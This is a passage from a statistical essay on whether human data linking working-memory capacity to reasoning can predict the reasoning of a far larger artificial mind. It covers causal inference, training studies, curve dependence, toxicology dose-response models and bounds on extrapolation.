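Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that two brains can be nearly identical because one is a damaged version of the other. In a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some might do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, but someone who has built an ordinary car that does two miles an hour isn't necessarily an afternoon away from a rocket car. Similarly, much of the variation in human intelligence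 may come from harmful mutations. New ones keep appearing as natural selection removes others, and this balance would produce a range of abilities however hard it was to improve the basic design.

Grace is writing about how quickly AI will pass through the human range, but the reply also applies to predictions beyond it. If people with a low k have slight faults in a memory system that works properly in others, the slope of 0.32 SD per item measures how much harm those faults do, and would be a poor guide to how much it would help to extend a system without them. Grace doesn't claim to know that harmful mutations explain most of the variation, only that we shouldn't call this unlikely until we learn more.

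If a parameter doesn't vary among living people, their data are equally compatible with a large benefit from changing it, a small benefit or harm, so the absence of a correlation isn't evidence for any of these. Someone who expects a large benefit needs other evidence, such as from other species, machines or an account of how the mechanism works.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this for brain size. He writes that there is little solid data on how adding neurons changes human intelligence when everything else stays the same. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human ability, doesn't seem to have had a brain even twice the average size. Yudkowsky thinks other factors probably explain von Neumann's output, rather than enormous returns from a slightly larger brain. He does expect researchers with brains four times as large to achieve more than a group of ordinary researchers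 with four times as many members, but admits to "considerable handwaving" about this.

When a parameter varies between people, human data can rule out some claims about its effects. As Yudkowsky observes, a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically make someone superintelligent, because some people have brains that large and aren't. Working memory also varies widely (the students' SD is 23% of their average), and the line rises only gently across that spread. Any large returns to capacity would therefore have to lie beyond the human range, or come from a change to the memory system that no living person has.

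## Whether raising the parameter would raise the outcome

The students' line describes how reasoning scores differ between people with different memory capacities. Nobody enlarged a student's memory and then checked whether that student reasoned better. For another student with k = 5, the line would predict a reasoning score about 0.55 SD above average, which would be a fair guess whatever the reason for the correlation. But the line can predict the effect of building a mind with k = 40, or of enlarging an existing mind's memory, only if capacity itself contributes to better reasoning.

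### Correlation without an effect

Memory and reasoning would correlate if something else affected both, even if neither affected the other. Hagemann and colleagues mention the psychologist Alan Baddeley's suggestion that some people try harder on both kinds of test. Reasoning could also affect memory, as Kyllonen and Christal acknowledged. For example, a good reasoner might notice that the coloured squares form a pattern and remember several of them as one group, which would raise k.

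Suppose that concentration helps with both tests. With everything measured in SDs, let a be the effect of concentration on k, b its direct effect on reasoning, and c the effect of k itself on reasoning. If nothing else connects the two tests, the correlation between them is

r = c + a × b

The students' data give only r, which is .24. Many combinations of a, b and c produce that figure, and they disagree about what would happen if someone enlarged a mind's memory to forty items and left its concentration alone:

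| Effect of concentration on each test (a and b) | Part of r due to concentration | Effect of capacity (c) | Predicted reasoning for k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .24 | 11.8 SD |
| .40 | .16 | .08 | 3.9 SD |
| .49 | .24 | 0 | 0 SD |
| .60 | .36 | −.12 | −5.9 SD |

In the last row, extra capacity does harm, but students with larger memories still reason better because they also concentrate better. Researchers who measured concentration could compare students who concentrate equally well, but they would have to do the same for every other possible common cause, including those nobody has thought of.

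### Differences between people and changes within one person

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that a pattern found by comparing people need not hold within any one of them. Imagine three students who take a memory test and a reasoning test on three days:

| Student | Worst memory day | Middle day | Best memory day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 items, 11 puzzles | 3 items, 10 puzzles | 4 items, 9 puzzles |
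| B | 3 items, 15 puzzles | 4 items, 14 puzzles | 5 items, 13 puzzles |
| C | 4 items, 19 puzzles | 5 items, 18 puzzles | 6 items, 17 puzzles |

If we compare the students' averages, each extra item remembered goes with four more puzzles solved. But for any one student, remembering an extra item goes with solving one puzzle fewer, perhaps because the effort they put into the memory test tires them. If student A remembered five items one day, the comparison between students would predict 18 puzzles, while A's own record would predict 8.

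The two patterns are certain to agree only under a condition called ergodicity, which requires that everyone varies in the same way and that averages and correlations stay constant over time. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested for this agreement in 101 adults aged 20 to 31. Each did nine tasks testing working memory, longer-term memory and perceptual speed in about a hundred sessions over six months. The researchers used a person's scores on eight of the tasks to predict how far above or below their own average they would score on the ninth that day. After slow trends such as practice gains were removed, predictions based on correlations between people were no better than guessing the person's average for almost all the tasks. Predictions based on correlations in the person's own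 record were more accurate.

This is a reason for caution about the students' line, but it doesn't test the line directly. None of the nine daily tasks was a standard reasoning test, and a person's good and bad days may depend more on mood and effort than on how much their memory can hold. The two patterns also differed less for working memory than for the other abilities.

In the same study, the latent correlation between the working memory tasks and a separate reasoning test was .82 to .96 before the hundred practice sessions, depending on how fast the tasks ran, and .50 to .68 afterwards. The drop was clear only for the two slower speeds, but it suggests that people who practise a memory task improve partly through skills that help with that task and little else.

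### Training

If larger capacity causes better reasoning, exercises that enlarge capacity should improve reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported such an improvement. Their volunteers practised dual n-back, in which they heard a series of letters while a square moved around a screen. They responded whenever the letter or the position matched the one n steps earlier, and n went up as they improved. They trained in 8 to 19 daily sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards they did better than untrained volunteers at repeating digits and at matrix puzzles, the kind of pattern test that the 256 students took. Training accounted for 7% of the variance in the puzzle scores, equivalent to a gap of roughly half an SD between the groups, and people who trained for longer gained more. The trained volunteers did not improve on a test of remembering while reading.

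Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, point out that Jaeggi's comparison group did no training at all. Any demanding programme might have produced the same gain, for example by making people more motivated in the second test. Later experiments therefore gave some volunteers a different programme:

| Experiment | Training | Comparison programme | Result on reasoning |
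|---|---|---|---|
| Chooi and Thompson, 2012 | 8 or 20 sessions of 30 minutes | n-back at a fixed difficulty | No gain, though scores on the trained task rose by 34% or 44% |
| Redick and colleagues, 2013 | 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes | Visual search | No gain; the trained group's scores fell on six of eight reasoning tests |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2013 | 20 sessions of about 40 minutes | Tracking moving objects | No gain |

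In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 studies of working memory training. They measured its effect as g, the difference between trained and comparison groups, in standard deviations. According to Hagemann and colleagues' summary, g was about 0.8 on the trained tasks or very similar ones, 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on broader abilities such as nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

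Capacity may still have a small effect on reasoning. If the students' correlation is entirely causal and training really adds 0.3 SD of capacity, reasoning should rise by 0.3 × .24, or about 0.07 SD, which is consistent with what the 87 studies found. An experiment that compared only final scores would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, and Thompson and colleagues had about 20. The results do count against the highest estimates. If the latent correlation of .85 were causal, the same training should have raised reasoning scores by about 0.26 SD, and the combined studies would probably have detected that.

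Training may also have failed to enlarge capacity. Thompson and colleagues' volunteers improved greatly at n-back but not at two other tests of working memory. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, which compared six weeks of online training with two control groups, also found no convincing gain in capacity. Guye and von Bastian (2017) didn't find one either in 142 people aged 65 to 80 after 25 sessions. If capacity didn't rise in these experiments, they can't show what would happen if it did.

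Even a gain on an unfamiliar memory test may not mean that working memory has improved in general. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?*, a 2022 review of brain-imaging studies, suggests that trainees may have learned strategies that suit only certain tasks. Someone who learns to remember 1, 9, 4, 5 as the year a war ended can repeat longer strings of digits, but that strategy won't help them keep track of the shapes in a puzzle.

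Watrin and colleagues tried to address the objection that earlier training had been too short. Young (2022), in *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, reports that they followed 225 German pupils, aged about 14 at the start, for two years. About half trained for an hour every two weeks, 40 hours in all. These pupils improved much more than the others on three kinds of memory task, and the researchers' analysis suggested a general gain in working memory as well as better skills at each task. But their intelligence scores did not benefit. This is stronger evidence against the capacity account than a null result after four weeks. However, the pupils had practised versions of the three tasks used to measure their progress, so shared strategies could explain some of the apparently general gain.

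Smaller studies of children have produced similar results. In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, a study of 69 children, Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017) found that ten training sessions improved memory but not intelligence. In a 2025 pilot study, *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, training in mental control did not improve matrix scores either. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) tested arithmetic. After six sessions, the trained children had better working memory and were better at exact calculation, but not at estimation. The study concludes that training helps with a new task only as far as the task uses the trained processes.

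The best evidence that raising working memory can raise other abilities comes from first-graders in Mainz, Germany. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 classes, with 572 children, to normal lessons or to 25 daily half-hour sessions of working-memory training in place of some lessons. The teachers presented the training as ordinary schoolwork, so the children didn't know they were in an experiment. Their working memory improved at once, but their scores on matrix puzzles improved only after six months. After a year, the trained children were 0.24 to 0.38 SD ahead on matrix puzzles, geometry and resisting impulses. Three years later they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

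If memory worked only by giving children more room to think during a test, their reasoning should have improved as soon as their memory did. The delay better fits Berger and colleagues' explanation that children with better working memory learn more from their lessons, and what they learn helps them learn more. Most training studies track results for only a few months, so they would miss such an effect. Watrin's pupils did not benefit even after two years, but they were teenagers, and six-year-olds may have more to gain. We still can't tell whether the benefit in Mainz came from larger capacity or from a habit the sessions taught, such as ignoring distractions.

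### Taking capacity away

Researchers can't reliably enlarge working memory, but they can occupy part of it. Hagemann and colleagues randomly assigned 60 students to four groups and asked them to solve 18 matrix puzzles while a metronome ticked once a second. On each beat, one group had to say a random digit from 0 to 9, another counted repeatedly from one to four, and a third pressed four keys in a fixed sequence. The last group ignored the metronome.

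Only the students who had to produce random digits solved fewer puzzles. Having to do so accounted for 15% of the variance in scores. Because students were randomly assigned, motivation or general ability can't explain the difference. The result is good evidence that something in working memory affects reasoning.

To find out how much reasoning depends on working memory, Hagemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 other students and replaced the puzzles with three memory tests. This time the four conditions explained 32%, 36% and 48% of the variance in scores, or about 40% on average. If solving puzzles took little more than working memory, the extra tasks should have lowered scores on both kinds of test about equally. They conclude that reasoning must also depend on other things.

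The contrast is smaller than the figures of 15% and 40% suggest. The higher figure includes the effects of counting and pressing keys, which lowered performance on two of the memory tests but none of the puzzles. When the researchers compared the random-digit condition with the other three, the difference explained 15% of the variance in the puzzles and 17% to 30% in the memory tests. That comparison understates the damage to memory, because two of the other groups were also struggling. The conclusion probably still holds, since the effect was significantly larger for memory when the researchers analysed both experiments together, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

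It is also unclear which mental processes the random-digit task disrupts. A student has to remember recent digits, choose a rare one, avoid runs such as 4, 5, 6 and keep switching back to the puzzle. Hagemann and colleagues admit that the task disturbs a collection of processes. A 1974 experiment by Baddeley and Graham Hitch filled storage more directly. People judged whether statements such as "A is not preceded by B" were true, and those who had to keep repeating six random digits were slower than those who repeated a single word. But other psychologists have used the same statements as a memory test, so the result may show only that one memory task interferes with another.

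*The effect of working memory load on intelligence test performance*, from Heidelberg University, describes a later experiment with 121 people that tested whether extra load lowers test scores more under time pressure. It did not, although memory and reasoning correlate more strongly when tests have strict time limits. So part of the correlation on fast tests probably comes from something other than the processes the load disturbed.

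All these experiments make working memory worse. Suppose a puzzle requires keeping three things in mind. Reducing a student's capacity from four items to two would make the puzzle very hard, but raising it from four to forty would make no difference. The experiments do not show whether performance keeps improving as capacity rises to forty or stops improving at four.

### Harder puzzles and the number of rules

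If people with larger memories reason better because they can keep more partial results in mind, their advantage should be greatest on puzzles with many parts. Matrix puzzles can test this. An easy one might have a single rule, such as that the shapes in the first two columns add up to the shape in the third. In a harder one, the shape may follow one rule, its shading another and its orientation a third.

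The researchers who tested the 256 students examined whether k mattered more in puzzles with more rules. These puzzles were harder, as expected, but the correlation between k and solving a puzzle did not rise. After a correction for restricted range, it was .18 for one rule, .18 for two, .06 for three and .16 for four. The researchers found no rise with their other memory tests either, and concluded that capacity does not cause differences in reasoning.

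In 2014, another team had found that the correlation did rise with difficulty. They argued that the flat pattern appears only where memory and reasoning are weakly related overall. Nearly everyone solves the easiest puzzles, so those puzzles can't correlate strongly with anything. If the overall correlation is high, the harder puzzles must correlate more strongly with memory. Memory and reasoning correlated at .56 in their sample, compared with about .33 in two earlier studies that had found no rise.

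This makes the flat pattern in the 256 students weak evidence against capacity. Their correlations were low, and only two of the puzzles had a single rule. With a sample of this size, chance could easily hide a moderate rise. But the argument also weakens the evidence for capacity in the 2014 sample, since any ability that correlated strongly with the whole test would produce a rise there, whether or not it involved storage. The number of rules may not be a good measure of how much a person has to remember, because they can work out the rule for the shapes, set that part of the puzzle aside and then work on the shading.

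### What might connect memory and reasoning

On the capacity account, storage itself limits problem solving. A person with more places for goals, hypotheses and partial solutions can solve problems that overflow a smaller memory. The prediction for k = 40 requires this account to be correct, at least if the builder only adds places.

Others think the common factor is control of attention. A student who can ignore distractions will remember more coloured squares and also stay on track in a long puzzle. Hagemann and colleagues' results fit this quite well, since reasoning suffered when people had to produce random digits, which demands constant control, but not when they counted to four, which demands little. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* (2025) reports that training attention slightly improved children's performance on matrix puzzles. If attention is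 what matters, extra places would not help a mind that could not control what went into them.

Shipstead, Harrison and Engle propose in *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* (2016) that memory tests and reasoning tests measure complementary abilities. Memory tests mainly require people to hold on to information, while reasoning tests also require them to let go of it. Someone who suspects that the shapes in a puzzle are rotating has to keep that idea in mind while testing it, then drop it if it fails. People who are good at one tend to be good at the other because both abilities depend on attention, but neither causes the other and they can conflict. A mind that could hold forty items but was no better than ours at discarding them might fill up with hypotheses it had already disproved.

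A fourth possibility is that reasoning depends on connecting items. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) found that tests of combining pieces of information into a structure predicted reasoning at least as well as tests of storing and processing them. Four items form 6 pairs, and forty form 780. A mind with k = 40 might therefore gain far more than the number of items suggests if it could also keep track of the relations between them, and very little if it could not.

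These accounts are hard to separate with the students' data because the abilities go together in living people. An engineer could change one ability and leave the others alone, and then it would matter a great deal which ability had produced the correlation.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

A better experiment would have to raise k itself in a randomly chosen group, by training, a drug or some other means. The other group would follow an equally demanding programme that should not change capacity. The researchers would check the gain with memory tests that the participants had never practised and that leave little room for strategies, and they would test attention to see whether it had changed too. Several reasoning tests would be better than one, and the results from Mainz suggest repeating them for at least a year.

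If someone found a way to add one whole item to k, such an experiment would need only about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.32 SD gain in reasoning that the students' line predicts. Different groups could receive different increases, to test whether the second extra item helped as much as the first. No known training comes close to adding a whole item, which is 1.3 SD of the students' scores; training usually adds about 0.3 SD on unpractised memory tests. If the gain from one item did turn out to be 0.32 SD, we would know that the slope is causal between three and four items, but not whether it stays the same at larger values.

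## Measuring how far the prediction depends on the chosen curve

Suppose that the correlation is entirely causal, and that an extra item adds 0.32 SD of reasoning for a person with an average memory. The prediction of 11.8 SD could still be wrong, because another 256 students would have given a slightly different slope, and because the true relationship may not be a straight line. Statisticians can calculate how much the choice of students matters, but they can't use the same data to determine whether the line stays straight up to forty items, which matters far more.

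### The interval around the line

A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample to another. For the average outcome that a fitted line predicts, it is

SE = s × √(1/n + z² ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of people, z is the distance of the target from the average in SDs of the parameter, and s is the typical scatter of people around the line. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and the term with z² reflects uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope hardly matters near the average, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance.

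For the students, s is √(1 − 0.24²), or about 0.97 SD of reasoning. A mind with k = 40 has z = 48.96, so

SE = 0.97 × √(0.004 + 9.40) ≈ 2.98 SD

A 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from about 6 to about 18 SD above average. At k = 4.78, two SDs above the students' average, the same calculation gives a margin of only 0.27 SD either way.

This interval is for the average score of many minds with k = 40. A prediction interval for the score of one particular mind must also allow for individual scatter. Near the students' average, scatter increases the margin from 0.12 SD to 1.9 SD. At k = 40, it widens the interval only to between 5.6 and 17.9 SD, because uncertainty about the slope is much larger than the scatter.

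Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line all the way to forty items. Testing more students with k between 1 and 5 would not check that assumption, but it would make the prediction about a mind nobody has seen look more precise. If the researchers had tested 25,600 students and found the same correlation, the interval for the average would run from 11.2 to 12.3 SD.

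*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) illustrates this with presidential approval. An analyst could use American data to estimate fairly well how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same formula would produce an estimate, with an interval, for a rise of 200 points. That interval would be correct if the model were correct, but nobody has much reason to trust the model that far from the data.

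### Four curves for the same students

We can see how much the prediction depends on the straight line by replacing it with other curves. Let d = k − 3.28, the distance in items from the students' average. All four curves below pass through the average student and have a slope of 0.32 SD per item there.

| Curve | Formula | k = 1.78 | k = 4.78 | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.32d | −0.48 | 0.48 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
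| Logarithm | 1.05 ln(k/3.28) | −0.64 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Saturating curve | 0.96(1 − e^(−d/3)) | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Parabola | 0.32d − 0.03d² | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.8 | −28.7 |

About 95% of the students should lie between k = 1.78 and k = 4.78, two SDs either side of the average. Over that range the curves differ by at most 0.17 SD. They differ most at the ends, where the margin of error around the line is 0.27 SD, so the students' scores are compatible with all four curves.

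At k = 40, the curves give very different predictions. The straight line predicts a mind that reasons better than any human ever has. The logarithmic curve adds 0.73 SD for each doubling of capacity and predicts a level that about one person in 230 reaches. The saturating curve levels off at 0.96 SD, a level that about a sixth of students reach. The parabola peaks at k = 8.6, returns to the average near k = 14 and then falls without limit.

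Most people would immediately reject a prediction of −29 SD because of what they know about minds and tests, but the students' data give no reason to reject it. The 95% interval of 6 to 18 SD contains none of the other three predictions.

Could a larger study tell the curves apart? To compare two of them fairly, we should let each shift up or down and become steeper or flatter until it fits as well as it can. Let v be the average squared gap that then remains between them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

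n = (2.8 × 0.97)² ÷ v

people. Between the line and the parabola, v is only 0.00057, so n is about 13,000. The other results, assuming normally distributed capacities, are:

| Curves to tell apart | People needed |
|---|---|
| Line and logarithm | about 3,500 |
| Line and saturating curve | about 4,000 |
| Line and parabola | about 13,000 |
| Logarithm and saturating curve | over 100,000 |

Psychologists could find out whether the relationship bends within the human range by testing a few thousand people, which is feasible. Finding out how it bends would be much harder, because a logarithm and a saturating curve are nearly identical between one item and five, although the logarithm eventually keeps rising while the saturating curve levels off.

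A small sample of minds outside the range could tell us more about which curve is right than an enormous sample of ordinary people. If we could test minds with k = 10, and they scattered around the curve as much as students do, about 75 of them would be enough to tell the logarithm from the saturating curve, but no living person has k = 10.

### Estimating the cancer risk from low doses

Toxicologists have to make decisions despite a similar problem. They often know what a chemical does at the high doses workers or laboratory animals receive, but need to know what it does at the much lower doses the public receives.

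Ethylene oxide is a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment, and it causes cancer. Steenland, Seals and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimation with Epidemiologic Data When Response Attenuates at High-Exposure Levels*, studied 5,138 women who had worked with it, 232 of whom had developed breast cancer. They estimated each woman's cumulative exposure in ppm-days, the concentration in parts per million multiplied by the number of days. Risk rose with exposure but flattened out among the most heavily exposed. The researchers then calculated what constant concentration, breathed for a lifetime, would cause a 1% excess risk of breast cancer. Five models that all fitted the data reasonably well gave these answers:

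| How risk depends on cumulative exposure | Concentration for a 1% excess risk |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0400 ppm |
| Line that bends exponentially | 0.0113 ppm |
| Two straight pieces, the first steeper | 0.0100 ppm |
| Square root | 0.0016 ppm |
| Logarithm | 0.00005 ppm |

The highest estimate of the exposure that adds 1% to the risk is 800 times the lowest. A logarithm or a square root rises very steeply near zero, so in those models a tiny exposure is enough to add 1%. The straight line has to pass near the risks of the most exposed women, where risk levels off, so it is too shallow at lower exposures.

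These answers are fairly close to the data. Someone who breathed 0.04 ppm for seventy years would accumulate about 1,000 ppm-days, well within the women's range, and someone who breathed 0.00005 ppm would accumulate about one. So the models disagree by a factor of 800 at the lower edge of the data, whereas k = 40 is thirty-five items beyond the upper edge of the students' data.

The square-root model fitted best overall, but Steenland and colleagues recommend models that are straight or nearly straight at low doses, partly because they are easy to interpret. Another reason is how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates small risks. It finds the concentration that causes a 1% excess risk, takes the lower end of the 95% interval to be cautious, and draws a straight line from there to zero, unless there is good evidence that the way the chemical works calls for a curve. If the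 lower end were 0.004 ppm, the line would put a one-in-a-million risk at a ten-thousandth of that concentration. With a strongly curved model, the result would depend heavily on whether the EPA started its line at a risk of 1% or 0.1%.

EPA and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality used different models to estimate the concentration of ethylene oxide that carries a one-in-a-million cancer risk. EPA's model, which has two straight pieces, puts it at about 0.0001 parts per billion (ppb). The Texas model, which is close to a straight line, puts it at 0.24 ppb, more than 2,000 times higher. Both agencies relied on the same group of workers, according to *Characterization of Background Exposures to Ethylene Oxide in the United States*. *Investigation of Ethylene Oxide Genotoxicity Dose–Response to Inform Cancer Risk Assessment* attributes the gap to models that fit with "equal statistical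 validity", and favours the Texas model because ethylene oxide causes cancer by damaging DNA.

The curve seems to account for much of the difference, but it doesn't account for all of it, because the agencies also counted different things. Only EPA included breast cancer. Texas also counted deaths from lymphoid cancers instead of new cases, and EPA's risk estimate for new cases was more than double its estimate for deaths. In the National Academies' *Review of Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's Ethylene Oxide Development Support Document* (2025), an expert committee agreed that neither curve fits the lymphoid cancer data better. It advised Texas to choose whichever fits better at the lowest exposures, since those are closest to what the public breathes, and thought the two-piece model might.

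EPA adopted its current estimate in 2016. That estimate put the risk about 60 times higher than the figure the agency used in 2006 and led to stricter limits on large sterilising plants in 2024, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). In March 2026 the agency proposed changes to those rules, and EPA (2026) expects the changes to save about $630 million. EPA is also asking whether the 2016 estimate is still suitable and whether it should consider the Texas estimate.

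More curve-fitting would not resolve such disputes. In an earlier discussion of animal tests, the National Academies considered data on the pesticide chlordane and on benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke. At the lowest dose tested, the data were consistent with no added risk and also with an added risk of 2% to 6%. The National Academies concluded that narrowing this range would require a better understanding of how low doses affect cells.

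Regulators can act without that understanding because they have agreed that underestimating the risk is the worse mistake, so they lean towards overestimating it. There is no such agreement about a mind with k = 40. Someone who feared such a mind would rather overestimate it than underestimate it, while someone paying to build one would prefer the opposite mistake.

### Measuring distance from the data

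King and Zeng call a prediction model-dependent if it changes when one well-fitting curve replaces another. Analysts usually try only a few convenient curves, so King and Zeng wanted to measure this dependence without trying every possible one. They proved that two curves can disagree more the farther the prediction is from the data.

Let x be the target and x\* the centre of the data, and let g₁ and g₂ be two curves that fit about equally well there. Suppose that the first curve is nowhere steeper than L₁ and the second nowhere steeper than L₂. The gap between them at the target can be written as

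g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(x\*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(x\*)] + [g₁(x\*) − g₂(x\*)]

The last bracket is close to zero, because the curves agree at the centre. The first bracket is how far g₁ moves between the centre and the target, which can't be more than L₁ times the distance. The second can't be more than L₂ times the distance. Therefore

gap ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance

If neither curve ever rises or falls by more than 0.32 SD per item, the gap at k = 40 can be as large as 0.64 × 36.72, or 23.5 SD. The line and the logarithm differ by only 9.1 SD. To reach 23.5 SD, the second curve would have to fall by 0.32 SD per item all the way from the average, which the students' data would rule out. But the data couldn't rule out a curve that followed the line up to k = 5 and then fell at that rate, and the gap would then be close to 23.5 SD.

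The proof limits how much two curves can disagree, but it doesn't show that they will disagree, and two similar curves may agree far beyond the human range. The steepness limits are also assumptions about a region with no data. They exclude sudden jumps, such as a memory system that stops working beyond a certain size.

King and Zeng use the convex hull as a simple test of whether a prediction is an extrapolation. With one variable, the hull is the span from the lowest value in the data to the highest. If the data lie at 0, 1 and 3, then 2 is inside the hull and 200 is outside. With two variables, each person is like a pin in a board, and the hull is everything inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins.

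The test is most useful when a prediction involves several parameters. If people with large memories also tend to think quickly, a mind with k = 5 that thought as slowly as the slowest student might lie outside the band, even though some students have k = 5 and others think that slowly. Checking each parameter separately would not reveal this.

A second measure shows how far a target is outside the data. It divides the distance between two points by the range of the data, so no two people in the sample can be more than 1 apart. If the students' capacities ran from 1 to 5 items, a mind with k = 40 would be about 9 away from the average student.

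Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in 2008 that the hull test is too conservative. They would count a prediction as an extrapolation only if the target lay outside the values possible in the population, whether or not those values appeared in the sample. Chance affects which values a sample includes, so a value just beyond its edge may be ordinary in the population. They also argued that with many variables, hardly any point falls inside the hull.

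King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that this definition replaces evidence with an assumption about the population. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so if we assumed one, no prediction would count as an extrapolation. Even k = 40 would not, since a normal curve assigns some tiny probability to being 49 SDs above average. Even if the assumed distribution were right, it would not show that the line stays straight that far out.

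They answered that with many variables, most points are outside the hull because the data really are sparse. Ten variables, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion combinations, and a thousand people can fill at most a thousand of them. This seems right, and it weakens predictions about minds that differ from ours in many ways at once.

Sambanis and Michaelides have a point about targets near the edge. A mind with k = 5.1 fails the hull test just as a mind with k = 40 does, but at 5.1 items the four curves still agree to within 0.15 SD. The objection makes no difference for k = 40, which counts as a possible human value only if we take the far tail of the normal curve literally.

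King and Zeng say that looking for a better-fitting model is futile in such cases, because there are no data at the target to test the models against. An analyst needs better data, better theory or a different question.

### Assumptions that allow bounds

Recent work has made it clearer what kind of theory would help. Data contain no information about regions they do not cover, so any guarantee there has to come from extra assumptions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a survey by Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), starts from this fact and describes several assumptions that researchers have used.

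Some methods assume smoothness, for example that the slope outside the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. Suppose the true relationship is logarithmic. Its slope falls from 0.59 SD per item at k = 1.78 to 0.22 at k = 4.78. If the slope stayed between those values beyond 4.78 items, a mind with k = 40 would score between 8 and 21 SD. This range widens in proportion to the distance from the data, yet it misses the true score of 2.6 SD because the logarithm's slope keeps falling below any slope in the data.

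We could assume something weaker, such as that the slope never changes by more than 0.06 per item. If we knew the height and slope at the average exactly, the straight line would then be off by at most 0.03d². This limit is useful close to the data, but it grows with the square of the distance from the average, so it allows scores from 0.8 to 3.5 SD at k = 10 and from −29 to 52 SD at k = 40. The parabola is the worst case this assumption permits.

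Another approach assumes that noise changes the capacity itself, and the curve then turns the changed capacity into a reasoning score. The usual model instead treats reasoning as a function of k, with noise added afterward. Under the new assumption, a student with a measured capacity of 5 might have 6 items available on the day of the reasoning test, and their score would then reflect the curve at 6. Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen proved that under this assumption, data can reveal the curve beyond the range of the measured values.

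In a real sample, though, the method can test the curve only over the range of capacities that the noise covers. The students scatter around the line by 0.97 SD of reasoning. If all of that scatter came from noise in capacity, the noise would have an SD of about 3 items, four times the SD of k. This is hard to believe, since lucky guesses and differences in effort must explain some of the scatter. Even then, two SDs of noise would take a student from 5 items to about 11, far short of 40.

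Extreme value theory, the survey's main subject, uses assumptions about the tails of distributions. Engineers use it to estimate from a much shorter record how high a river will rise once in a thousand years. It works because the largest values of many distributions follow the same few patterns. Gloria Buriticá and Sebastian Engelke extended this idea to curves. They convert both variables to a standard scale based on how rare each value is. On that scale, the typical outcome often follows a nearly straight line at the extremes, so they can extend the line with a controlled error, up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

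This limit is far too low for the students. On the standard scale, the highest of 256 students would be at about 5, while k = 40 would be at about 1,200 if capacities were normally distributed. A more basic objection is that Engelke and colleagues are concerned with rare events from the same source as the data, such as a record flood on the same river, which will happen if we wait long enough. A mind with a capacity of forty items would come from an engineer or a very unusual genome, so the pattern of rare human capacities need not apply to it.

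Some methods work at any distance, but they solve a different problem. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how someone who has seen cows only in fields could recognise one on a beach, or even on the moon. The background is new, but it does not determine whether the animal is a cow. They note that such extrapolation is impossible if the thing that has left its old range also determines the answer. This rules out the prediction for k = 40, which depends on capacity determining reasoning.

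### How errors grow outside the data

Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, calculate how much a small error inside the data can grow outside it. They assume that the true curve belongs to a known family, such as all straight lines or all parabolas. Then

error outside ≤ √κ × error inside

where κ is a "condition number" that depends on the family, the data and the target. For some curves in the family the error grows by exactly this factor, so no smaller factor would be safe.

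For the students and a target of k = 40, assuming normally distributed capacities, the factor works out as follows:

| Family that contains the true curve | Largest growth in error (√κ) |
|---|---|
| Straight lines | about 49 |
| Parabolas | about 1,700 |
| Cubic curves | about 48,000 |

The line and the parabola we fitted typically differ by about 0.03 SD among the students and by 40 SD at k = 40. The difference grows by a factor of nearly 1,400, close to the second figure. Allowing for one bend therefore makes the possible error about 35 times larger, and allowing for a second bend multiplies it by another 28.

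These are worst cases, so Hay and Sharon also offer a version that treats the direction of the error as random. This version gives much smaller factors in many problems, but it helps little here, because with parabolas errors would still grow more than 850-fold in half of all cases.

Their remedy is to use knowledge about the target region. They call a function an anchor if it provably lies within some distance δ of the truth there. Any prediction farther than δ from the anchor must be wrong, and moving it to the nearest permitted value always brings it closer to the truth. An anchor might come from the laws of physics or from a trusted simulation. There is some evidence that such knowledge helps in practice. Engelke and colleagues report that weather models based on physics perform better on record-breaking weather than models trained only on past data.

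The 36-puzzle test imagined earlier already gives us one anchor for k = 40. Scores on it can only run from −4.4 SD (no puzzles solved) to 2.8 SD (all of them), so the anchor is the midpoint, −0.8 SD, with δ = 3.6. Using this anchor lowers the line's prediction from 11.8 to 2.8 SD, raises the parabola's from −29 to −4.4 SD, and leaves the other two unchanged.

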